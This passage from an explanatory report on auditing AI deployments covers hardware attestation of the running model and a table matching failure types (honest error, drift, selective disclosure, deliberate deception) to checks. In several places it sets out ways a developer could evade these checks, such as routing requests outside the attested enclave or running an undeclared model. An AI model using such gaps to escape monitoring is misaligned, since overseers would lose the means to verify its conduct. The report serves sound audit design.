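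If Tern ran this way, the bank could compare the hash in the signed statement with the a91f… in the configuration record. This check would reveal a switch to another snapshot on the first request, without statistics. It would also reveal a cheaper model mixed in 20% of the time, because every answer has its own proof.

The prototype ran a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors and produced only about two tokens a second, compared with about 200 on a graphics processor (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of using a GPU, but based on their own prices it appears to be nearly 50 times ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens compared with 12 cents). The 21.7 figure seems to be for the ordinary processor without the enclave. They expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

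Cai and colleagues had already tested one such GPU, an Nvidia H100, and got a much better result. With 64 requests at once, a small Llama model produced 943 tokens a second inside the enclave and 971 outside it, a loss of less than 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15%. These tests used a single GPU, but a large commercial model needs many working together. Schnabl and colleagues described that setup as unsupported in 2025. The slowdown is therefore probably not the main obstacle for small models, but neither study shows that attestation is practical for a model like Fable 5.

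The proof depends on trusting the hardware maker. In the prototype that was Amazon, which also ran the cloud service. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by interfering with their memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which proof to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights.

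A valid proof also leaves out much of the configuration. The prototype attests to the model, the tests and the software in the enclave. A developer could also put the system prompt and a classifier in the enclave and have the hardware measure them. But the developer might run the classifier on another machine, or route some customers' requests elsewhere before they reach the enclave. Those customers would notice the missing proof only if they expected one and their software checked for it.

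Monitoring across requests fits this design especially badly. To protect privacy, Schnabl and colleagues start every session in a fresh enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage. A monitor that looks for patterns across sessions would presumably have to keep its data somewhere the proof doesn't cover. Hardware also can't prove that anyone reads the alerts.

The hardware measures which program is running, but not whether the program works. Attestation would have proved which code Lita was running, but would not have revealed that this code never merged a memory. Someone also has to read the software and confirm which code the hash corresponds to, which is why Cai and colleagues think the software around the model would need to be open source.

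### Which method finds which failure

A disclosure can be false because someone made a mistake, the system changed after the company wrote the record, or the company left something out or lied. An auditor rarely knows in advance which to expect.

| Failure | Example | Most useful checks | What may still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Staff believe a test network is closed | Test requests before each run | A control that nobody thinks to test |
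| Drift | A threshold changes after the audit | Automatic comparison of live settings with the record; repeated statistical tests | Small changes that add up; filters that attackers learn to beat |
| Selective disclosure | The record omits a customer with no filter | A query covering every account; comparison of logs with bills and computing records | A system with its own separate logs |
| Deliberate deception | Auditors' accounts get stricter filters | Accounts the company can't identify; attestation | False logs that agree with one another; systems outside the attested hardware |

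Honest errors are the easiest to find, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that they deserve the most attention. Anthropic's open test network is an example. Test requests take little effort, and a company has good reasons to run them even without an auditor present. Drift is manageable if software checks for it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but an outside customer may notice only that something has changed.

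Selective disclosure is harder to check. An outsider has almost no chance of finding one customer's exemption, but an auditor who can search all the account settings could find it in minutes. The terms of access probably matter more here than the method, so the limits on the embedded assessors at OpenAI are a serious weakness. If the auditor can't search the settings, a company can answer every question accurately and still hide an exemption.

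Deliberate deception is the hardest thing to rule out, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do so only at their highest assurance level, which nobody can yet reach. Using several methods makes lying harder, because the company would have to falsify its settings, logs, bills and computing records consistently and keep every employee involved quiet. But a developer could still run an undeclared model on computers that appear in none of the records the auditor sees. Attestation wouldn't reveal this model, because it proves only what is running on the machines that take part.

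Some honest failures are nearly as hard to detect. A limit that slightly weakens answers on a subject the auditor doesn't know about will look like an ordinary shortcoming of the model. A safety team that responds well to a drill may still misjudge a real alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Nobody can reconstruct a configuration that ended before the company began keeping logs, so the record should mark that period as "not verified".
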